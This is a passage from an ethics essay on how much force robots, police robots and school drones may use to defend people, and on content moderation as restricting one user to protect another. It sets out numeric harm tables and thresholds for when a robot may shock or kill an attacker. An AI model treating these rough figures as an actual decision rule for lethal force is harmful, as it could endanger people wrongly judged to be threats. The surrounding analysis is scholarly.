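Bolinger makes an exception for violent gangs. Someone who wears a gang's jacket patch has usually chosen to join and is telling everyone so. She compares the wearer to a car owner who tells a friend they may borrow the car, but later turns out to have needed it. The friend's mistake harms the owner, but the owner can't complain because they invited it. The patch is evidence of danger, and by the same reasoning it also weakens the wearer's complaint if someone wrongly treats them as a threat.

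The exception is reasonable in principle but risky to automate. Some teenagers join gangs because refusing is dangerous, and others wear the colours without knowing what they mean. Software trained on police photographs to recognise "gang clothing" may mostly learn how young men dress in the areas police photograph.

Software can make more mistakes about some racial groups than others even when race isn't one of its inputs. Rite Aid's watchlist was supposed to identify individuals, but FTC lawyers alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. If the software is less accurate for one group, the same alert is weaker evidence against members of that group, and a robot that uses one average error rate for everyone will overestimate p for them.

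## Choosing how much force a robot or drone may use

Once the robot in the lobby is sure enough that A is attacking B, it has to choose how to respond. From roughly least to most harmful, it can warn A, call for help, block him, hold him, incapacitate him with something like pepper spray or an electric shock, or kill him. Necessity and proportionality apply at every step. Suppose A has a knife and will kill B if nobody intervenes, so that all six responses are worth considering. A death again counts as 1,000 units of harm, and the other figures are just as rough.

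| Response | Harm to A | Chance of saving B | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 20 per cent | 200 |
| Call for help | 1 | 30 per cent | 300 |
| Block | 2 | 50 per cent | 500 |
| Hold | 10 | 75 per cent | 750 |
| Incapacitate | 40 | 95 per cent | 950 |
| Kill | 1,000 | 99 per cent | 990 |

Every step up to incapacitation is easily worth taking. Going from a hold to an electric shock adds 30 units of harm to A and averts another 200, so the shock is necessary even if harm to A counts in full. Killing him adds 960 units and averts only 40 more, so it is unnecessary unless harm to A has a weight below 0.042. The weight of 0.05 that fitted several of McMahan's cases would narrowly rule out killing. If killing were certain to save B, the cut-off would rise to 0.052, and a robot using the 0.05 weight should kill A. Nobody can estimate such chances to within one percentage point,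 which is a good reason to govern killing by a fixed rule.

If A is only using his fists, B again faces 10 units of harm. Even at a weight of 0.25, the 40 units of harm that a shock does to A count as 10, so the shock is no better than doing nothing. The hold also makes the shock unnecessary.

The order of the steps is less fixed than it appears in the table. Calling a guard is mild, but calling armed police may endanger A more than a hold would, as in the case of the boys handcuffed outside Kenwood High School. A hold that presses on the neck or chest can kill. Blocking A may also trap B in a corner. The robot need not try each response in turn. If A is already stabbing B, waiting to see whether a warning works wastes time, because the robot can shout while it moves.

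### What changes when the defender is a machine

Suppose A is waving the knife in an empty lobby. A human guard who has to stand near him might run a 5 per cent risk of being killed, which is 50 units of expected harm. Even if harm to A counts as much as harm to the guard, that could justify giving A an electric shock that does him 40 units of harm. A robot in the guard's place runs no such risk. It can lock the doors, keep people out and wait for A to calm down, so the shock is unnecessary.

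*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) leaves out cases in which a robot defends only itself. If an attacker destroys an expensive robot, the owner can seek compensation, so the loss doesn't justify using force. The robot has much less reason to wait once the attacker reaches a person, because the victim suffers for as long as it waits.

A blow to the robot is also weak evidence that A is an aggressor. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) analyses cases where a robot behaves reasonably but its approach still makes somebody feel threatened, so hitting it may count as self-defence. A robot that responded to every shove with more force would use that force on people who shoved it out of fear. It should back away if B is safe, and increase force only in response to what A is doing to people.

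Distance can make human operators calmer too. Cooney and colleagues mention the hope that people controlling military robots from safety will avoid mistakes caused by fear and exhaustion. They also mention a warning to the United Nations that operators may develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. Both outcomes seem possible. Either way, a pilot in no danger has a weaker excuse for excessive force than a frightened guard.

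### Choosing the tools in advance

A robot can use only the tools its maker gave it. Suppose the lobby robot has no arms, only wheels and a canister of pepper spray, and A is punching B. Blocking A does him 1 unit of harm and spares B 7 of the 10 units she would otherwise suffer. Spraying him does him 40 units of harm and spares her all 10. The spray is unnecessary unless A's harm has a weight below 0.077, so the robot should block A, which leaves B with 3 units of harm. A robot with arms could have spared her all 10 by doing A 5 units of harm.

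Philosophers, including Schwartz in 2020 and Haeg in 2025, have discussed human defenders who limit their own options. Suppose B could have carried pepper spray but brought only a gun, and now has to shoot A to stop him from killing her. If necessity depends only on the options she has when he attacks, she may shoot. But then a defender can make any amount of force necessary by leaving milder tools at home. If her earlier choice counts against her, A can complain that she had a fair chance to keep a gentler option. But she might then have to let A kill her because she didn't bring pepper spray.

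This is easier to resolve when a machine uses the force, because the person who chose its tools is not the person who needs protecting. B shouldn't lose her protection because a manufacturer saved money on arms. The robot may therefore use the mildest tool it has that will work, provided the harm is proportionate. The manufacturer or buyer should answer to A for the part of the injury that a better design would have avoided. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about Gibraltar, faulting the planning of the operation more than the soldiers' decision to fire.

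No robot can carry every possible tool. Cooney and colleagues list nets, sticky foam, smoke, high-pressure water, chemical irritants and dazzling lasers, among others. A fair standard might require makers to include a milder tool when they can foresee incidents that call for it and it costs little compared with the harm it would prevent.

Makers also limit a robot's options by leaving out harsher weapons. In 2022, Axon Enterprise stopped developing drones with tasers after much of its ethics board resigned, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Board members worried that the drones would stun innocent pupils or that hackers would abuse them. A weapon that would help in one real attack may injure harmless people in many false alarms, although the family of someone whom a taser might have saved could object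 to Axon's decision.

### Drones in American schools

The best current example of these choices is Campus Guardian Angel, a drone system that the Austin company Mithril Defense sells to schools. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 pupils, was the first to install it. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) puts the planned number of drones there at 39. By July 2026, at least nine schools were due to have the system: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Florida's legislature paid $557,000 for the state's pilot programme and has since approved another $564,000.

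The drones sit in boxes until somebody raises the alarm, usually a teacher with an app or a panic button. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that a camera whose software detects a weapon can also trigger them. The alarm goes to a control room in Austin, where a team of 12 is on duty around the clock, according to The Washington Times (2025). Human pilots there fly the drones through the school over the internet, using live video and a digital model of the building. Some are former competitive drone racers, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026).

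The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, described its rules on force to Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*. The pilots start with a siren and order the gunman to drop the gun and lie down. If he doesn't, they cover him in pepper spray. If he keeps going, they fly a drone into him at 50 or 60 miles per hour, which Marston compares to a blow from a baseball bat. The drones send live video to the police throughout. The system can therefore warn an attacker, call for help, do some blocking and incapacitate him, but it can't hold anyone.

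Both the company and the press call the drones non-lethal. The Washington Times reports that they weigh four to six pounds. At the speeds Marston gives, one carries roughly four to eight times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour, and pitched baseballs have occasionally killed people. A plastic drone probably spreads the blow more than a baseball does, but anyone setting rules for these machines should assume that ramming someone in the head could kill them.

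On nearly any theory, even that would be proportionate against a gunman who is shooting pupils. The harder cases involve lesser threats. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a pupil pulled a knife. A rule based only on the weapon would treat a fifteen-year-old who lunges at somebody with a knife the same as one who takes it out to look tough, though ramming would be hard to justify against the second.

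Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* reports that the company has given 25 demonstrations. In drills at Champion High School in Boerne during the winter holidays, drones searched a quiet building for a pretend gunman. At Deltona, three drones circled a plastic dummy with lights and strobes before an officer tackled it. These exercises show that the drones can fly indoors and find a target, but the dummy couldn't run, shoot back or hide in a crowd of frightened teenagers.

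The company also claims that a drone can reach a gunman within 15 seconds. Pilots must first locate him, which is probably harder than flying there, since a drone at 50 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres in that time. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, and that gunmen may have moved to another part of the building before anyone works out the location. The drones can break some windows, but they can't get through a closed door unless somebody opens it.

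A virtual-reality experiment provides some evidence for the general idea from outside the company. In it, 150 university participants played a school shooter while an autonomous robot tried to get in the way. When the robot moved directly in front of them and used a siren, lights and smoke, they shot 46.6 per cent fewer victims than when there was no robot. But the robot was not one of Mithril's drones, and people playing a part may react to smoke and sirens quite differently from a real attacker who expects to die.

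Critics worry most about the pilots hitting the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they might mistake a fleeing pupil or a police officer for the gunman. Kenneth Trump, president of the consultancy National School Safety and Security Services, adds that pepper spray rarely stays on one person, so it could affect pupils with asthma or the officers coming to help. Such harms to bystanders would need a lesser-evil justification. Preventing several people from being shot could easily justify them, but they would have no such justification if the alarm were false.

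Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask pupils, parents and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings. Blad reports 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States between January and late May 2026. If about 30 of the country's roughly 100,000 public schools had such a shooting each year, and the nine schools with drones were typical, there would be a shooting at one of the nine about once every 370 years. False alarms will come much sooner, so it would be more useful to record how often they launch the drones, how long the pilots take to recognise them and how close they come to using force in the meantime.

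Some potential buyers have set a lower limit on force. A reporter contacted two Texas school districts for *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?* (Magill, 2025), and neither seemed interested in drones with pepper spray or flash-bang grenades. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, mentions reported discussions about adding tasers and pellet guns, which ended when the school refused permission because the weapons might hit the wrong person. An unarmed drone that finds the gunman and shows him to the police would provide some of the benefit of an armed one and avoid most of these risks.

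### Dallas and the limits that followed

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas. Other officers cornered him in a college building. After long negotiations failed, they put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him and detonated the explosive. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

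Johnson was clearly an aggressor, and killing him was proportionate to the deaths he threatened. It is less clear that killing him was necessary. He had said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, so waiting was also risky. But he was surrounded, and the danger Brown described was mainly to officers who might approach him. A robot that can carry a bomb to a gunman without risking an officer can also carry a camera, a telephone or tear gas. If those had failed, the police could still have used the explosive.

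Police have used robots more gently in other standoffs. Cooney and colleagues describe one in 2019 in which a robot brought a barricaded arsonist a phone for negotiating and a vape pen he had asked for, and the standoff ended. This case shows why police should reconsider milder options once a robot arrives, though it doesn't show that Johnson would have surrendered. An arsonist who wants a vape pen is easier to bargain with than a man who wants to kill police officers.

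People have since proposed several ways to limit police robots. Some proposals would ban all weapons. In Washington, DC, the Metropolitan Police Department's *Frequently Asked Questions About MPD's Drones Policy* rules out arming its drones, even with less-lethal weapons. Other proposals would allow lethal force only as a last resort, as San Francisco's supervisors briefly did in 2022. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, have promised not to let anyone weaponise their products.

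None of these would necessarily have covered Dallas. The robot was an ordinary bomb-disposal machine, and the police improvised the weapon that night. A ban on autonomous killing would not have applied either, because people steered the robot and set off the explosive. *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) examines a separate issue, the ethical problems of automating the force that the state authorises police officers to use. A rule that covers cases like Johnson's has to govern what the police do with a robot, whatever equipment it came with. It could, for instance, forbid them to kill with a robot unless somebody is in immediate danger that neither waiting nor a milder tool can deal with. On the facts above, officers could still argue that Johnson met that test, but they would have to explain why they couldn't have used the robot to try something else first.

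### Arming robots that evacuate the wounded

Arming a robot that carries wounded soldiers off a battlefield is easier to justify than arming one that would protect only itself, because the patient has a life to defend and the robot doesn't. Under the First Geneva Convention, medical personnel may carry arms to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protected status. If a soldier is about to shoot a helpless man on a stretcher, it seems odd to let a human medic fire but forbid a robot to do so.

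The argument against arming the robot is that its patient may be safer if the robot is visibly harmless. An enemy who sees a gun on a moving machine can't tell whether it will fire only in defence, and may therefore destroy it. Medical staff are also not supposed to use their weapons to resist lawful capture, so an armed robot would have to distinguish soldiers coming to capture its patient from soldiers coming to kill him, perhaps in the dark and under fire.

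Armour, smoke and speed would protect the patient without raising that problem, so they are better where they work. If they regularly fail because attackers ignore the medical markings, the case for arming the robot gets stronger, since it then gains little by looking harmless. Even so, a human operator should probably decide whether to fire, because a mistake could make the enemy distrust other medical robots.

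### What people say they would accept

In *Robot Self-defense*, Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public in Japan about robots that defend people, varying the type of defender and the force it used. Cooney and colleagues extended the work to the United States with the same videos. They recruited 304 people in Japan, keeping 299 valid responses, and 307 in the United States, keeping 249.

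Each participant watched eight animations of eight seconds each, in random order. In each one, a defender steps in to protect a victim from an attacker. Five show only non-lethal force, and the defender is a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. The attacker is human in three of these five and a robot in the other two. In the remaining three animations, a human attacker uses lethal force and a humanoid robot responds with lethal force, with a push or by disarming him. Participants rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions, from 1 to 7.

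People in both countries gave their highest ratings to the robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker, and their lowest to the self-driving car and the robot that used lethal force. Only the car in Japan scored below the middle of the scale, so on average people did not clearly reject even lethal force. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, whereas Americans showed no significant preference between the human and the humanoid. Americans were also more accepting of lethal force by the robot than Japanese participants were.

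These ratings fit the necessity requirement quite well, since people preferred less force against the same lethal attack. But the defender prevents the attack in every video, so nobody had to choose between a push that might fail and a gunshot that would probably work, and that choice is what makes necessity difficult. The comparison between countries is less reliable. About 69 per cent of the Americans recruited were men, compared with 48 per cent of the Japanese, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to favour force more. The researchers also had to discard nearly a fifth of the American responses and hardly any of the Japanese ones.

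Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments, with 80 and 100 participants, about delivery robots that witness violence. Participants agreed more with humans intervening than with robots intervening, although they often thought the robots would be more effective. Filming was among the responses they preferred. The scenarios included violence by police officers as well as by civilians, and the researchers recommend treating police violence as a special case. Filming a beating does the attacker little direct harm and may deter him, but if he carries on, it gives the victim evidence without protecting them.

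Surveys can show makers that people may not want defence added to a machine they bought for something else. A car that knocks down an attacker may save somebody, for example, but many people, at least in Japan, don't seem to want their cars to do it. Surveys can't show how much force is right, however.

### When the threat stops

Suppose A drops the knife and lies down. He is no longer liable to harm, as in the case where he had stopped for good and was walking to the lift. His interests counted for less only because somebody had to suffer and he was the reason. Now nobody has to suffer, so any further harm to him should count in full.

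The robot often can't be sure that an attacker has given up. Cooney and colleagues warn that attackers may pretend to comply and then start again. Suppose the robot is holding A, an unarmed attacker who has stopped struggling. Holding him until a guard arrives would do him 1 more unit of harm, but if he broke free and attacked B again, B would suffer 10. If harm to A has a weight of 0.25 when he is still a threat and 1 when he isn't, the robot should keep holding him only if the chance that he will attack again is above about 9 per cent. If the designer mistakenly used 0.25 in both cases, the threshold would drop to 2.5 per cent, and the robot would keep holding people who had almost certainly given up.

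A could have avoided creating this doubt, so perhaps he should bear a little more of the burden it creates, rather like Clark's bluffer with the unloaded gun. That might justify holding him for an extra minute while the robot checks for another weapon, but not spraying him as a precaution.

Doctors face a similar question when an attacker and his victims arrive at a hospital together. From about 2008, Israeli Medical Association guidance let doctors treat the victims first even if the attacker's injuries were worse, on the principle that charity begins at home. In late 2015, after objections from Physicians for Human Rights Israel, the association reversed this and told doctors to go by medical need alone. The First Geneva Convention already required this for wounded soldiers, including enemies.

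Reducing the weight on A's harm matters mostly in intermediate cases. If A is bleeding to death and B has a broken arm that would cause only 10 units of harm by waiting, A should go first at any weight above 0.01. If waiting would instead cause 300 units of expected harm to A and 100 to B, the doctor treats A first at full weight, but at a weight of 0.25, A's 300 units count as 75 and the doctor treats B first.

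The argument for treating B first is serious. A is the reason there are too few doctors, so by Montague's reasoning he should wait. McMahan's definition of liability even covers harm that is a side effect of correcting an earlier wrong. If everyone knew that A was a culpable attacker, and his injuries were exactly as urgent as B's, it would be hard to object to treating B first.

Doctors rarely know that much. In October 2015, during an attack at the bus station in Beersheba, a guard shot Haftom Zarhum, an Eritrean asylum seeker he had mistaken for an attacker. Bystanders then beat Zarhum, and he died. Doctors following a rule to treat attackers last would have put him last too. Going by medical need also spares doctors from judging guilt during an emergency. A court can do that later, with better evidence and no patient waiting for treatment.

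The same reasons apply to a robot that gives first aid, and the school drones may soon do similar work. In the drills at Champion High School, they carried medical supplies to actors playing the injured. A drone with one tourniquet should take it to whoever needs it most urgently, even if that is the disarmed gunman whom another drone has just knocked down.

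## Restricting one user to protect another in content moderation

A platform that deletes A's threat against B resembles the lobby robot stepping between them. It restricts one person to protect another, it can choose milder or harsher means, and it may have mistaken a joke for a threat. But A loses some of his ability to speak instead of getting bruised, and his readers lose the chance to hear him. The readers are bystanders, so A's conduct doesn't reduce the weight of their interests. Suppose that if a post is deleted, A loses 4 units and his readers lose 3, while B is spared a loss of 5. At equal weights, deletion causes a total loss of 7, so the post should stay up. If A's interests have a weight of 0.25, the weighted loss falls to 4 and the post should be deleted. But if the readers would lose 5 units, the post should stay up at any positive weight for A's interests.

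The comparison works best when A has threatened a particular person and the post is still online. Often, though, the harm has already happened. If B read the insult last night, deleting it today protects her only from further harm, such as strangers joining in. People also disagree more about whether a post is harmful than about whether a punch is. A post that looks like harassment to one reader may look like fair criticism of a politician to another.

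Sometimes there is no particular victim. In February 2026, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and the account's name included a racial slur. The picture is rather like the gang patch in Bolinger's exception, since the user chose it and showed it to everyone. But B would have to be anyone the profile might intimidate. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took up the case in December 2026 and has not yet ruled.

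### The journalist and the bullseye

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) shows the options better because it has a clear victim. It concerns an Instagram user, A, with more than 70,000 followers. A twice posted the face of a journalist, B, with a bullseye over it, and called her a whore in another post. B said that A had also stalked her offline and that his posts had set off a barrage of threats from his followers.

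Meta could have hidden the posts or stopped recommending them to strangers. Either measure would have restricted A only slightly, but many of his followers, the people B had most reason to fear, could still have found the posts. These measures are better suited to posts that are nasty but not threatening.

Deleting a post and warning its author does more. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments above one threshold unless readers changed a setting, and deleted comments above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so differences in what happened next probably came from the intervention. The researchers also adjusted for cases where Facebook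 didn't follow the score, for example because a user had reported a comment.

Deleting a first-time offender's comment roughly halved the number of their further comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week, from an average of 0.23 to about 0.11. The effect lasted for at least four weeks, by which time these users were posting about as much as before. In threads with up to 20 comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour.

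In short threads, deletion reduced later interventions by about 63 per cent, but it also reduced later comments by almost half, so part of the effect may be that people commented less. The study measures only the rule-breaking that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would appear to have reformed. It also compares deletion with hiding only at the scores where Facebook switched between them, so its results may have little bearing on threats as blatant as the bullseye.

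The next option is suspension, but Instagram doesn't suspend accounts for breaking its rules. Meta restricted A's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each time he lost only live broadcasting and could still post pictures of B. The Board doubted that these restrictions did much good and suggested making an account read-only for a set period.

The remaining option is a permanent ban, which Meta imposed and the Board upheld. Suppose a one-year suspension would do A 20 units of harm and a ban 100, and that B would suffer 200 if he came back and threatened her again. The ban's extra 80 units are justified only if the chance of another threat is above 40 per cent, or above 10 per cent if A's harm counts a quarter as much as B's. The Board took his many earlier violations as a sign that warnings and penalties didn't work on him. That is some evidence for a ban, but it is weaker than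 it looks because nobody had tried a penalty that stopped him from posting. The severity of the threats is a better argument. If the next one might end in a shooting, 200 units is far too low, and even a small chance of another threat is enough to justify the ban.

The Board was more critical of how long Meta took. B had to complain to Meta employees she knew. Meta removed the insult after a first review but found the bullseyes only in a second. A victim without such contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to A, since an earlier response might have given him a chance to change.

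### When online penalties should end

A platform can't directly see when a user stops being a threat, so it has to judge by how much time has passed. Meta's strikes, which are marks against an account for breaking the rules, expire after one year. For most violations, Meta doesn't give a strike if the post is more than 90 days old, and for more severe ones the limit is four years. These limits are crude, but somebody who has followed the rules for a year is probably less of a threat than somebody who broke one yesterday.

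A permanent ban has no such limit. The Board said a long but temporary suspension might sometimes protect people just as well as a ban while leaving the user a chance to reform. It also defended A's ban as a deterrent to others. A's liability doesn't obviously justify banning him to deter others, because he is responsible for the danger he poses to B, not for what other users may do to other journalists.

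Warnings matter because some people break rules without knowing them. In a survey reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they had broken. Many of these people resemble the attacker who makes an honest mistake, and telling them the rule may be enough to stop them from breaking it again.

Bans also affect a user's audience. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), a study by two Meta researchers, examined six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The researchers followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts. The removals took place on different dates, so the researchers could compare the audiences of organisations that had already been removed with the audiences of those still on Facebook.

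Before the removals, people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts per day. Afterward they saw nearly half a post less, a useful but not dramatic drop of about a tenth. The loss of the removed members' own posts accounted for only part of this drop. The people who had viewed those posts most saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but within about two months they too were below their earlier level. The study relied on Facebook's own classifier to identify hateful content and couldn't track people on other sites.

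Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used browsing data from 112,705 people to study the weeks in early 2021 when Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, was offline. Other fringe sites grew, and total activity on such sites went up. This is compatible with the earlier result, since losing a whole network gives users a reason to move together that losing a few leaders doesn't. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers still disagree about whether bans work. After his ban, A kept posting elsewhere, but to a much smaller audience. That is probably a real improvement for B, though it leaves B far from safe.

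### Writing rules for millions of cases

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how large platforms moved away from treating each post as an individual right that overrides other interests. They now balance interests across the whole system, which Douek calls proportionality, and expect some errors, which Douek calls probability.

Proportionality in content moderation is a method taken from constitutional and human rights law. A platform asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it advances that aim, whether a milder restriction would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to speech. The last two questions resemble necessity and proportionality in self-defence, but the platform asks them about a rule rather than a single blow. A ban on all pictures of bullseyes would have protected B, but it would also have restricted archery clubs. A rule against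 putting a bullseye over a person's face protects people nearly as well and restricts much less speech.

Probability matters because no rule works perfectly. When the Oversight Board examined Meta's systems in 2022, the company was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes.

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that correcting individual mistakes is a poor way to govern content moderation, and that regulators should look at the decisions made before any case arises. Douek is right that most of the harm comes from those earlier decisions. But an acceptable error rate is little comfort to a person whose account was wrongly removed. Appeals also provide some of the best evidence that a rule is failing, so a regulator who neglected them would know less about the system too.

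Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongly removed content at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. The total is hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which A would want to know, or how many threats stayed up, which matters more to B.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) combines rules for whole systems with rights for individual users. Article 14(4) requires platforms to apply their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to the rights of everyone involved, including A's freedom of expression and B's safety. Article 17 requires a platform that removes A's post, makes it less visible or suspends his account to give him specific reasons, tell him whether it used automated means, and explain how he can challenge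 the decision. Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide his complaint. B can use the same procedure if she reported a post and the platform refused to remove it.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and "for a reasonable period of time". When deciding whether to suspend someone, platforms must consider how many such items the person has posted, what proportion of the person's posts these make up, how serious they are and, where possible, what the person intended. Their terms must also explain their policy on the length of suspensions.

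The Act doesn't say how long a reasonable suspension is. Article 23 doesn't clearly rule out a permanent ban under a platform's own terms, but the ban would still have to be proportionate under Article 14(4). A single credible death threat might justify a permanent ban, though ten rude comments over five years probably wouldn't.

### Weighing users by who they are

In the cases so far, how much protection A or B gets has depended only on conduct. Meta has also made it depend on identity, in at least three ways.

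Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by listed users an extra human review before Meta removes them. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* puts the number of listed users and other entities at about 660,000 in October 2021. They included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Meta listed the advertisers partly to protect its revenue. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name to the list.

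Wrongly removing a post by someone with a large following affects many readers, which is Meta's main defence, but a harmful post by the same person also reaches more people. Under the earlier formula, multiplying both the harm of a wrongful restriction and the harm of the threat by 1,000 doesn't change how sure a system must be before it acts. A large audience is therefore a good reason to check a decision more carefully, but not to leave the post up in the meantime. In December 2022, the Oversight Board found that Meta left such posts up while it made its decisions, which took more than five days on average. Meta also couldn't show that the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the programme allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

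The argument for listing dissidents and human rights defenders is better. Unlike advertisers, they have enemies who file false reports against them, so a report about one of them is weaker evidence that they have broken a rule. This lowers the probability that the user is an aggressor, without changing how much weight anyone gets.

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed not to delay action on the most severe content, and partly agreed to separate users listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly because marks might attract attackers and false reports. That worry is fair for dissidents, but the Board had proposed compulsory marks only for groups such as officials, candidates, media organisations and business partners. Other users could have chosen whether to be marked.

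In the second example, Facebook changed how it weighed attacks on different groups. Until 2020, its software treated insults to all racial groups alike. A comment such as "white people are stupid" got the same score as an antisemitic slur, according to The Independent. An internal document from April 2020, cited in a Washington Post investigation carried by the Press Herald, classed about 90 per cent of the hate speech Facebook took down as contempt for white people and men. The software missed many of the worst attacks on minorities. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes the project that followed, which the company called WoW, for "worst of the worst". In its first phase, Facebook gave a lower priority to comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans", and deleted about 10,000 fewer posts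 a day.

Some evidence supported the project. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) reports that researchers had asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, and that even white conservatives found those aimed at minorities the most harmful. If those posts did cause the most harm, the change was like allowing for B's brittle bones, since it corrected estimates of harm without changing how much weight anyone received. Facebook nevertheless rejected the researchers' fuller recommendations, partly out of concern for what the company called "conservative partners".

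The argument against relying on group averages is that they may be wrong about an individual. A white teenager whose classmates send him racial abuse every night may suffer more than a senator who never reads her messages. As with deciding where to put a guard, this objection has less force when the averages only guide what the software searches for. Once somebody has reported a post, the moderator can look at how it affected that person and has much less justification for relying on the average.

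In January 2025, Meta said it would start using automated scanning mainly for severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on users' reports for the rest. In a statement quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that scanning for all violations had led to "too many mistakes". Both removals and wrongful removals then fell. But a system that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if it is no more accurate. To tell whether users were better off, one would also need to know how much more abuse they saw.

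Meta rewrote its hate speech rules at the same time. The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta cited political and religious debate as the reason. Readers do benefit from public argument about these subjects, and their interests count in full. But the exception covered insults to individuals, and Meta didn't extend it to insults based on race or religion. Gay users therefore lost a protection that others kept, though they had done nothing wrong. Critics of the 2020 project had complained that it protected people unequally. The same complaint applies here, and there is less evidence about harm to answer it.

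### Language models as moderators

Unequal protection can also come from software that misclassifies some groups' posts. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers of the time were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this from the people who labelled their training data. Labellers rated fewer tweets offensive when told which dialect each tweet was probably in.

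Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models, which read and apply a written policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a plan to make this change over several years and keep human reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult cases. A model that understands context ought to do better with words whose meaning depends on who says them.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, one each against Black people, gay people and women. Some members of each group also use the slur among themselves with affection or pride. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers compared those judgements with the output of four general language models and four models built for moderation.

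None of the eight models reliably agreed with the communities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and nearly all fell below zero on the slur against Black people. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every friendly use as harmful. Adding definitions to the instructions helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved most after the researchers told it that friendly uses broke no rule, but it also became more lenient towards real abuse.

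The results probably overstate the problem for the best systems now available. Most of the models date from 2024, and several are small. WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not posts. The community members were also told to assume the author belonged to the group, whereas the basic instructions gave the models no background about the post. A platform often knows something about the author from earlier posts or friends' replies, and could give the model that information.

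Still, Chance and Chang point out that whether a post survives can depend on which company's model the platform has bought, a problem that better average accuracy might not fix. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) mentions the opposite worry, that one dominant model could lead to the same judgements everywhere. A user whose posts that model misjudged would then have no other platform to turn to. The survey also describes research in which moderation tools on civic websites handled content about minority groups inconsistently and often gave no clear explanation.

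Mistakes by moderation software hurt victims as well as people it wrongly treats as aggressors. If someone quotes an insult to show what she was sent, software that reacts mainly to the words will punish her along with the sender. Mistakes can also leave people without help. *Whose Judgments Count* (2026) finds that when some groups are missing among crowdsourced moderators, users get unequal protection from posts they find toxic.

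### Turning the system on the victim

A harasser doesn't have to wait for the software to make a mistake about B. He can ask his followers to report her.

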